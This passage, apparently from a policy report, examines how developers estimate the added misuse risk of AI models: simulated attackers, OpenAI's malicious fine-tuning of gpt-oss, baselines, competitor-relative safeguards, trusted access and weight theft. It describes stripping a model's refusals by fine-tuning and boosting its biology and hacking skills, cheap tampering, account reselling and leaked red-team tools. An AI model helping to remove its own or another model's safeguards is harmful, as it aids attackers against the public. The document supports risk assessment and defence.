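The nine experts disagreed much more about how AI affects the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about how it affects the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the disagreement carries through to the final estimate. If experts' estimates of the success rate range from 10% to 30%, and their estimates of the number of attackers range from 100 to 10,000, the success rate can change the total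 by a factor of three, while the number of attackers can change it by a factor of 100.

The experts also disagreed more as the hacking tests became harder, so their estimates were least certain for the most capable models, where a company would most need them. The language models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their estimates of increases in the numbers of attackers and attacks were often lower. The language models' estimates also showed less uncertainty, so agreement among them could make an estimate look more reliable than it is.

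More uplift trials wouldn't settle most of this disagreement. They can measure whether volunteers succeed and how much they get done in a day, but not how many criminals will start using a model or how many people who have never attacked anyone will decide to try. Assessors need police records, intelligence, incident reports and data on misuse of AI services to estimate those numbers.

The record of past attacks can help check these estimates. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, the modelers should review it. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the past risk could plausibly have been. It is a weaker check on estimates of future risk, because a new AI model could make an attack possible for people who had never been able to attempt one.

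## How strong an attacker to simulate before releasing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses them or rely on filters, account bans or monitoring. The actor-relative and worst-case definitions are nearly the same for such a model, so the disagreement is more about the practical question of how much skill, data and computing power testers should give the attacker they simulate.

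The strength of the simulated attacker can decide whether a release goes ahead. Testers who only type requests into the finished model may see mostly refusals and conclude that it's harmless, while those with a training team and a few million dollars may find that the same weights are capable of much more harm.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes four levels of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

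Tse and colleagues think how these groups interact matters more than any one group, because amateurs can use a model after professionals have removed its safeguards. They therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, even if amateurs are the main worry.

They also recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, partly because attackers can modify the weights and partly because more people get access. The first reason applies only if the developer tests the model as released. If the developer has already tested it after hostile retraining, lowering the threshold to allow for retraining would count the same danger twice. Wider access could still justify a lower threshold.

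### OpenAI's attacker

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of other open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which shows little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

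The attacker they imagined understood machine learning, had good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for better answers), could collect specialised data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit makes sense for estimating added harm, because someone who could build an equivalent model would gain much less from downloading this one.

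The limit depends more on expertise than on money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $4.2 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. An attacker with that budget would still lack OpenAI's data and researchers, and would also have to pay for failed experiments.

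Wallace and colleagues tested abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's policy, because gpt-oss was far from the policy's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

The researchers first rewarded the model in training for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero while largely preserving its other abilities. They then tried to improve its skills in biology, using specialist material and training it to make better use of web searches, and in cybersecurity, by having it practise on hacking puzzles.

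OpenAI's researchers used the company's most effective reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match. They also noted that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of the biology data. The test therefore assumed, in effect, that someone more skilled had prepared the model for the novices described in OpenAI's "High" threshold.

### What malicious fine-tuning changed

The training made the most difference in biology. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the experts' level of roughly 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this capability.

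The main closed model the researchers used for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High". For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, and on average the modified model did about as well as o3.

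OpenAI also compared the models with human experts. Its model card covers the final release version and the research paper covers a slightly earlier one, so a few results differ. In the model card, for example, o3 came first on tacit knowledge too.

| Biology test | Expert scores | How the AI models did |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | All above |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | All above the first and none above the second |
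| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | All below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below |

The models were therefore better at answering questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness would matter most to a novice, who can't easily find the error without help.

Malicious fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. The modified model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and without hints, no model completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals didn't improve its results.

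Repeated attempts might have helped an attacker more. The researchers estimated that the model could solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 tries at each. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers could perhaps make that many attempts. A group trying to break into a live network unnoticed probably couldn't, because hundreds of failed attempts would attract attention. The model could therefore be nearly useless to the second group, even if its members were skilled.

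OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" in either domain, even after this training. The company also compared it with three open-weight models already available to download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model, which they accepted might add a small amount of biological capability.

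The "worst case" in the paper's title is the worst case for only one type of attacker in mid-2025. The researchers used fairly little training data and simple supporting software, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those.

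The ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes in its abstract that the net new harm from the release is limited. That is plausible, but the tests measured only the model's capabilities, which are one part of an estimate of harm.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and an outside researcher, Daniel Kang, to review its method before the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

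OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow. It wanted only recommendations for better ways to draw out dangerous abilities or for additional tests, and its staff had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. The reviewers first saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and results from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had already tried the method.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to state how much computing power, expertise and data the attacker had, and METR considers the published paper's description adequate. METR also asked for checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI replaced an earlier version that had overestimated the models' scores. OpenAI also added training data more like ProtocolQA, reported how often the model refused, and showed how scores changed with more computing power.

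By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 recommendations, while OpenAI counted nine. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers. It declined to rerun every test with software that generates several answers and picks the best, because it expected little improvement. It also rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA, which covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, because no other test measured quite the same thing.

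METR's sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability, and OpenAI didn't. METR had good reason to ask, since the closed model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. Its failure to do so on the fourth, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important to keeping it below "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that the modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how close either model was to the threshold.

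METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights or whether OpenAI's thresholds were sensible. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might not want to hurt anyone, but its model could be more useful to a terrorist than the version OpenAI tested.

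### Setting a budget for the attacker

Other developers could state the limits of their simulated attacker as OpenAI did, but in a standard form. Zhang proposes this in the taxonomy introduced earlier, which has six attributes and divides most of them into five levels. For technical skill, the lowest level covers people who only write prompts. People at higher levels can run their own copy of a model, build software around it or change its weights, and those at the top can invent new methods.

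Zhang's budget levels run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, based partly on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas programme cost about $69 million. Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning between $1 million and $10 million, the same range as the budget OpenAI imagined.

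OpenAI's attacker could therefore outspend almost all of these plotters, though not Aum Shinrikyo. That makes the budget a fairly cautious assumption for terrorism, but it may be less cautious for other threats, since states and some criminal groups can spend far more. The historical figures also cover only what attackers spent, not what they could have raised if a better weapon had been available.

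Zhang wants testers to choose an attacker profile and then match their methods to it. One example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and has spent several months on the plan. This person can run a model but not retrain it. Zhang suggests simulating such an attacker using planning tasks and people with expertise in biology, because someone who already knows the science has less need to get it from a model.

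This approach lets other people check the assumptions. Two developers might both report that a model gives "experts" little help, even though one tested doctoral students for an afternoon and the other tested a funded team for months. Few company policies contain enough detail to reveal the difference. Among the 12 that Zhang surveyed in April 2026, one of the most specific was from the AI company Magic, which described a talented computer science undergraduate spending three months and $1 million on computing. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely published nothing of this kind.

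Testers who simulate an attacker with limited resources can still underestimate the risk if they apply those limits too literally. They might use only prompts because the graduate researcher can't retrain a model, but the researcher could download a copy that someone else had retrained, for free. If a group spent $5 million on such a copy and 1,000 attackers used it, the group would have spent only $5,000 per attacker.

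For open weights, a profile should therefore describe both the person who prepares the model and the person who uses it. The preparer should have the budget of the strongest group likely to share its work, while the user's laboratory skills and equipment can be modest. On this reading, Tse and colleagues' worst-case test and Zhang's bounded attacker are compatible, because one limits the preparer and the other the user.

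Developers have to judge who would share a modified model. People already share copies with the refusals removed, which are cheap to make. A group that had spent millions on a model for attacks might keep it secret to preserve its advantage or avoid the police. Developers could therefore report two results, one for a model that no longer refuses and one for a model with full specialist training. Wallace and colleagues tested both versions of gpt-oss. The first result applies to almost anyone who downloads the model, and the second mainly to well-funded groups, unless one of them shares its copy.

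### Who could match OpenAI's training methods

Few organisations could have repeated OpenAI's test in August 2025, because it required comparable training software, people who knew how to use it and experts to supply the data. Other leading AI companies and some states probably could have, but many of them had good models of their own. Attackers with enough skill to retrain a strong model but not enough to build one would gain most from gpt-oss.

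Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This barrier was lower for gpt-oss. The larger version fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which Zhang prices at about $40,000, and the smaller one can run with 16 gigabytes. Running a model is easier than retraining it, so these figures matter more for people who download a modified copy than for those who make one.

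Removing refusals costs far less than specialist training. Casper and colleagues estimated that tampering may cost only tens of dollars, so a developer has little reason to test an open-weight model only with its refusals intact. The simulated attacker's budget mainly affects how much additional skill testers should try to train into the model.

That budget goes out of date as costs fall. If specialist training cost $5 million on release day and the price halved every year, it would cost about $625,000 after three years and $39,000 after seven. In Zhang's terms, an attack that required the second-highest level of funding at release would then need only the second-lowest, which covers most of the terrorist plots in the European data. Better training software could also lower the level of skill required.

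A developer should therefore simulate the attackers a model could face for as long as people use it, not only those on release day. For example, it could repeat the test with ten times the budget. If the result barely changed, falling costs would be less of a worry. The hacking results for gpt-oss gave some reassurance of this kind, since none of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

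The computing power used to run a model matters as well as the computing power used to train it. Zhang cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute in which AI systems completed more hacking tasks when they had more computing power. Tests that use little computing power can therefore underestimate a well-funded attacker.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) shows how limiting the number of messages a model can use can affect a comparison between open and closed models. The researchers tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on a defensive task, writing rules that detect cyberattacks in computer records. When every model could use as many messages as it needed, the two best open models matched or outscored the two strongest closed ones, and one did so at less than a tenth of the cost. The task doesn't measure how well a model can attack, but a developer can no longer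 assume that open models are less capable than closed ones, as the modified gpt-oss mostly was in 2025.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Casper and colleagues surveyed models chosen in October 2025 and found malicious fine-tuning tests only for gpt-oss. Their selection predates the strongest releases of late 2026, which include Mistral's Large 4, Amazon's Ergo and the Kimi K3 family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

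None of these three developers appears to have published a malicious fine-tuning test of these models, or a description of the attacker they had in mind. No government appears to have published such a test either. The developers or governments may have run tests privately, but then outsiders cannot judge whether the imagined attacker was strong enough.

Amazon has published more than the others about its general approach. It says its developers will apply safeguards if one of its most advanced models crosses a capability threshold. Its policy describes a non-expert in its weapons threshold, and also a moderately skilled hacker with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge.

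In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) applied that policy to an earlier Amazon model. Their results don't carry over to Ergo, which is a different model. A test of Ergo could affect Amazon's choice of safeguards only if it was done before the release.

Some evidence about Kimi K3 comes from a competitor, Reflection, which ran a planning trial with ten novices. But the trial gives little idea of what a professional team could get from the model by retraining it, or how well the same novices would have done with the retrained version.

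Z.AI released GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, more gradually. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company cited the risk of misuse and first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered the model as an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order let Z.AI look for problems while it could still withdraw the model.

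A staged release can't replace testing with malicious fine-tuning, however, because vetted partners may not behave like attackers and the last stage still gives everyone the weights. Tse and colleagues themselves call worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They mention safety evaluations in describing the GLM-5.3 release but don't say what sort of attacker Z.AI assumed.

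Fear of helping attackers is a weak reason for developers to publish nothing about these simulations. Wallace and colleagues, for example, described their simulated attacker's skills and budget in one paragraph, but gave only a general account of the training and kept the modified weights private.

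## What the added risk is compared with

A developer that has simulated a strong attacker knows roughly what that attacker could do with its model. To estimate the added risk, it also has to decide what that attacker could do without the model. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss partly with open-weight models that anyone could already download. If it had compared gpt-oss only with a search engine, the same test scores would have suggested more added risk.

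Choosing a baseline is separate from choosing an actor, but an assessor can't choose a sensible baseline without knowing who the actor is. A search engine is a realistic baseline for almost everyone. A rival developer's model is realistic only for people who can access it, which may exclude a criminal whose account the rival has closed. A trained colleague is a realistic baseline for a scientist in a state programme, but a lone novice would have to find an expert willing to help with a weapon.

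Changing the baseline can also change which actor seems to gain most, as in this invented example:

| Chance of success (all figures invented) | Novice | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| With a search engine | 1% | 20% |
| With a rival's model | 9% | 22% |
| With a trained colleague | No colleague available | 25% |
| With the new model | 10% | 26% |

Compared with a search engine, the new model adds nine percentage points for the novice and six for the specialist. Compared with the rival's model, it adds one point for the novice and four for the specialist. A specialist who already has a trained colleague gains only one point.

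Real trials differ in the same way. Hong and colleagues' control group had the internet without AI, while Reflection's comparison group had Kimi K3.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for estimating how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse. It has six steps, illustrated here with phishing:

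1. Identify the threat, including the attackers, their resources and their method. This might be a small gang that sends personalised emails to steal passwords.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models, such as how many people the gang already tricks.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The gang may trick more people with AI-written emails, or the filters may catch those emails just as often.
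5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, for example by using AI to improve the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly the models will improve.

The assessor chooses the actor in the first step and describes the baseline in the second and third.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four studies, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of marginal risk. On their own, these studies couldn't show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this didn't make them wrong.

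The missing steps help explain why researchers disagreed. One study found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and critics replied that the information was already on the internet. Both claims could be true, because the critics were describing the baseline, which is what people could find without the model.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software vulnerabilities, because sophisticated attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but someone could now fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the model with people who had no editing skills. This helped unskilled harassers much more than skilled photo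 editors.

The judgement about software is now out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities, but the NCSC has since reported attackers using cheap open models. The researchers listed their assumptions, including that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically, so readers can see which ones to recheck.

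The framework leaves the choice of baseline to the assessor, who can compare publishing a model's weights with the current state of the world or with offering the same model as a hosted service. The second comparison requires checking how well the service's safeguards work, since users can sometimes get round them. The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues say it is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model.

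### Baselines in company policies and California law

A baseline can be fixed at one date or set of tools, or it can move as new models come out. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline in its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. A 2026 model could therefore reach it without being any more helpful than a 2025 model.

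OpenAI also uses a baseline to decide which dangers its policy covers. The harm must be "net new", meaning that the same threat actor could not cause it at the same scale and cost using existing tools without advanced AI. A weapon that a state can already make may therefore still count as a new danger if AI would let a novice make it.

In its May 2026 document for regulators, OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline for this threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. But OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement, so the 2021 baseline seems to remain in force.

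Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares using the model with recruiting a rare specialist, and a footnote suggests assuming a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

The definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53* (2025) excludes information a model provides if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The bill sets no baseline date for this comparison. The legislature added the exclusion in amendments that also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

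California's baseline can change as people publish more, but a rival's model doesn't count as a public source. If a company's chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the company can't rely on the exclusion just because another chatbot gives the same explanation. It's less clear whether the exclusion would apply if someone had copied that explanation onto a website.

The exclusion also doesn't depend directly on who is looking for the information. A method in a specialist journal may be public, but a novice may not be able to follow it. The words "substantially similar form" may partly solve this problem, because simple instructions for a novice are quite different from a journal article. Advice on why a user's own experiment failed would probably fall outside the exclusion too, since no public source would contain it.

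### Five releases that each pass

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success without AI. Companies release five models in turn, and each adds two percentage points to that chance. Under a safety rule, no release may add more than three.

| Release (all figures invented) | Chance of success | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | – | – |
| First | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
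| Second | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

If the assessor compares each release with its predecessor, all five pass. Together, they raise the attack success rate by ten percentage points, so 100 attempts a year would lead to 15 successful attacks instead of five. If the assessor keeps the original baseline, the first release passes and the second fails, because the total increase has reached four points.

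Small steps are also much harder to detect. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%. It would need only about 140 per group to detect the full rise from 5% to 15%. A company that ran a small trial before each release could therefore find no significant uplift five times in a row while the attacker's chance of success tripled.

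A fixed baseline would catch the problem at the second release, but it can give an odd result if another company ignores the rule and publishes the second model's weights anyway. The third model then fails by a wide margin, at six points. Blocking it would prevent only two of those points, because the attacker would still have the second model and a 9% chance of success.

### Lowering safeguards after a rival's release

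In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some references were vague. Amazon, for example, compared its models with "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

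OpenAI's clause is more explicit. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it first rigorously confirms that another developer has a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards, and if the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

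OpenAI therefore uses both kinds of baseline for biological weapons. The fixed 2021 baseline helps decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. A rival's release can affect how strong those safeguards must be. A model rated "High" would keep that rating after the rival's release, but OpenAI might weaken its safeguards.

Anthropic has gradually given more weight to what rivals do. Williams and colleagues report that its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press for regulation in the United States.

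In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to try to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says this honesty is better than promises a company wouldn't keep, but warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

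A company may find it hard to tell whether a clause like OpenAI's applies. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities, and may have to judge a rival's model from the rival's publicity. Developers also can't see all of a rival's safeguards. A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards could weaken its own protections needlessly.

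Even if the comparison is correct, lowering safeguards may still cause harm. Suppose an unprotected model has one million users, and a company with ten million users removes its filters to match. A determined terrorist may already have found the first model and would gain little. The change matters more for people who already use the popular model and would never have looked for an unprotected one. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about accidental harms, such as bad health advice, which probably increase with the number of users. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither model could do alone.

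Other industries rarely let a company lower its safety standards because a competitor is less safe. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best of them, so the standard becomes stricter as existing systems improve.

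According to Williams and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice seems to let companies compare security risks, such as theft of a model's weights, with those of open models. The Code is less clear about whether they can use competitors as a baseline for other safety risks.

### What each baseline is good for

The best argument for a moving baseline is that a company deciding whether to release a model controls only the risk that the release adds. If attackers already have an equally useful open-weight model, withholding the new one would deprive ordinary users of its benefits and protect very few people. Using a fixed baseline would mean counting harm that would happen anyway as harm from the new model.

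The argument is weaker when the company also controls the earlier models. If it ran the first four models in the example as hosted services, it could withdraw or restrict all of them, so it shouldn't treat the eight points they added as part of the background when it assesses the fifth. If the first four were open-weight models from other developers, the company would have a much better case for counting only the two points that its own model adds.

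A fixed baseline is more useful to people who have to deal with the total risk. A health service preparing for attacks, or a government deciding how much to spend on defences, needs to know that 15 attacks a year might succeed instead of five, whichever companies' models contributed.

A regulator could use both baselines by limiting each release to three points and all releases together to six. The fourth release in the example would then fail. But someone would have to track the total across companies, and the first three developers would have used up the allowance. The regulator could make this fairer by requiring every developer to strengthen its safeguards instead of blocking only the newest model, though that wouldn't work for weights already published.

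Fixed baselines also become harder to test against as they age. Researchers can block AI tools for a control group in 2026, but they can't easily recreate the internet of 2021 or make volunteers forget what they have learned from chatbots. The control group may do better than people would have done in 2021, so the model's help would look smaller. And if nearly every new model exceeds a threshold based on 2021 tools, a company would need a higher threshold or a more recent baseline to identify which releases add to the existing risk.

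## Whether a model stays with the users it was approved for

A developer may decide that a model adds too much risk if released publicly but very little if given only to a hospital or a software company's security team. That judgement holds only while the model stays with them. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a leak accounted for all the expected harm from the hospital's copy.

A criminal who takes over an approved account can use the model until the developer notices, while a thief who copies the weights can use it indefinitely. Attackers may not need to do either if another developer publishes a model that is just as good.

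### How trusted access works

Trusted access starts with vetting. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes identity checks similar to those banks run on new customers. The company wants to use objective criteria and automate more of the process over time, because it doesn't think anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". These checks can confirm an applicant's identity but not their intentions. A spy employed at a legitimate security firm would pass, and so would a consultant who turns to crime a year later.

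The developer then sorts approved users into tiers, so that each user gets only the abilities their work requires. Since August 2026, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Daybreak, has had two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Red covers simulated attacks, where a tester may need to break into a client's server to show how serious a flaw is.

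The developer monitors users after approving them. OpenAI's terms still forbid approved users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. The last rule is hard to enforce from request logs, which may show that someone built a working attack but not whether the target's owner agreed to it. OpenAI also warns that it may limit its more permissive models where it can't see how people use them, including for customers whose requests it doesn't store and some who reach the models through another company's platform.

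If monitoring reveals a problem, the developer can revoke access, very quickly if it hosts the model. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply, within days of their release. According to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Fable was still unavailable two weeks later. Taking the models offline stopped everyone from using them, including people who posed no danger. Revoking access also can't take back anything users have already obtained, such as a working attack on a common operating system.

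OpenAI justifies the programme by saying that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and their level of access. This position is close to the weak form of the actor-relative view.

### Who has access in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic at first differed on how many users to trust. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for wide release. It offered access through Project Glasswing, in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, and committed $100 million in usage credits to the project and other participants.

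Glasswing has since added roughly 150 organisations to the 50 or so already taking part, including some in energy, water, healthcare and communications (The Decoder, *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*). Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that in November Glasswing was still giving vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Google had started a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

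OpenAI uses trusted access both for specialised models and for parts of a public one. In September it said that its general model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned a broad release, but would initially limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which does better than Astra on most security tasks. A small group of Daybreak Red customers got it first, and OpenAI said the rest would follow within weeks. Organisations in the Red tier must use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, according to TrustList's directory listing *GPT-6-Cyber*. These measures make it harder to get in with a stolen password.

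OpenAI introduced a separate programme for life scientists with GPT-5 in August 2025. Approved customers in fields such as biodefence can get more detailed information that could help make either a vaccine or a weapon, though filters are still meant to block the most dangerous material. Vetting may be easier here, because a serious laboratory already has a biosafety officer and a record of what it works on. The benefits are harder to measure than in cybersecurity, where a developer can count the flaws that defenders fix.

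Every expansion brings in more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to target. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being used by someone who wasn't approved. The chance of at least one such case in a year is about 4% with 40 accounts and over 99% with 5,000, when the developer should expect about five. The gap in risk between the two companies' programmes is probably smaller than this, because a single Glasswing partner may have hundreds of employees with access.

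Developers also have a commercial reason to keep approving new users. Shao writes that OpenAI sees security products as an important way to sell more to businesses. An outside auditor could check whether the vetting becomes less strict as the customer list grows.

### Resold accounts and borrowed tools

As the NCSC reported in November 2026, attackers can use cheap open-weight models and can also get hosted ones through illegal resellers. A reseller opens accounts with an AI company, perhaps under a false name, and passes other people's requests through them. Hundreds of users may look like one customer to the company, and if it closes the account, the reseller can open another.

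Since 20 November, OpenAI has required anyone who runs a service that gives other people direct access to its models to get its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Criminal resellers won't apply, but OpenAI can now act against any unapproved reseller without first showing that its customers did anything harmful. The rule doesn't cover apps that only use a model in their own features, so the four-person email company from the earlier example wouldn't need approval.

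Tools built for defenders have leaked as well. The attackers that the NCSC observed run their models inside software that the agency, quoted by Martin, describes as "originally designed for red teaming". The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it. Anyone who judged Artex by its intended users would have considered it a defensive product.

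None of this shows that trusted access has failed. Martin's account of the NCSC report doesn't mention attackers using Mythos or OpenAI's specialised cyber models. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so they may not have needed a restricted model.

A state would have more reason to want one, and vetting is least reliable against states. Company thresholds don't make up for this. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that most cyber thresholds concern attackers with little skill and that companies generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups. A company's programme could therefore keep out nearly everyone its threshold describes and still admit a foreign intelligence service.

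### Stealing the weights

When Anthropic discusses theft, it refers to five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report ranks attackers by the size of operation they could mount and describes the defences a developer would need against each class.

| RAND's attacker class | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
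| Opportunistic professionals | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading states' standard operations | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

A developer at the third level should be able to stop the first three classes but not the last two. RAND's researchers thought that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would require much more investment over the following years.

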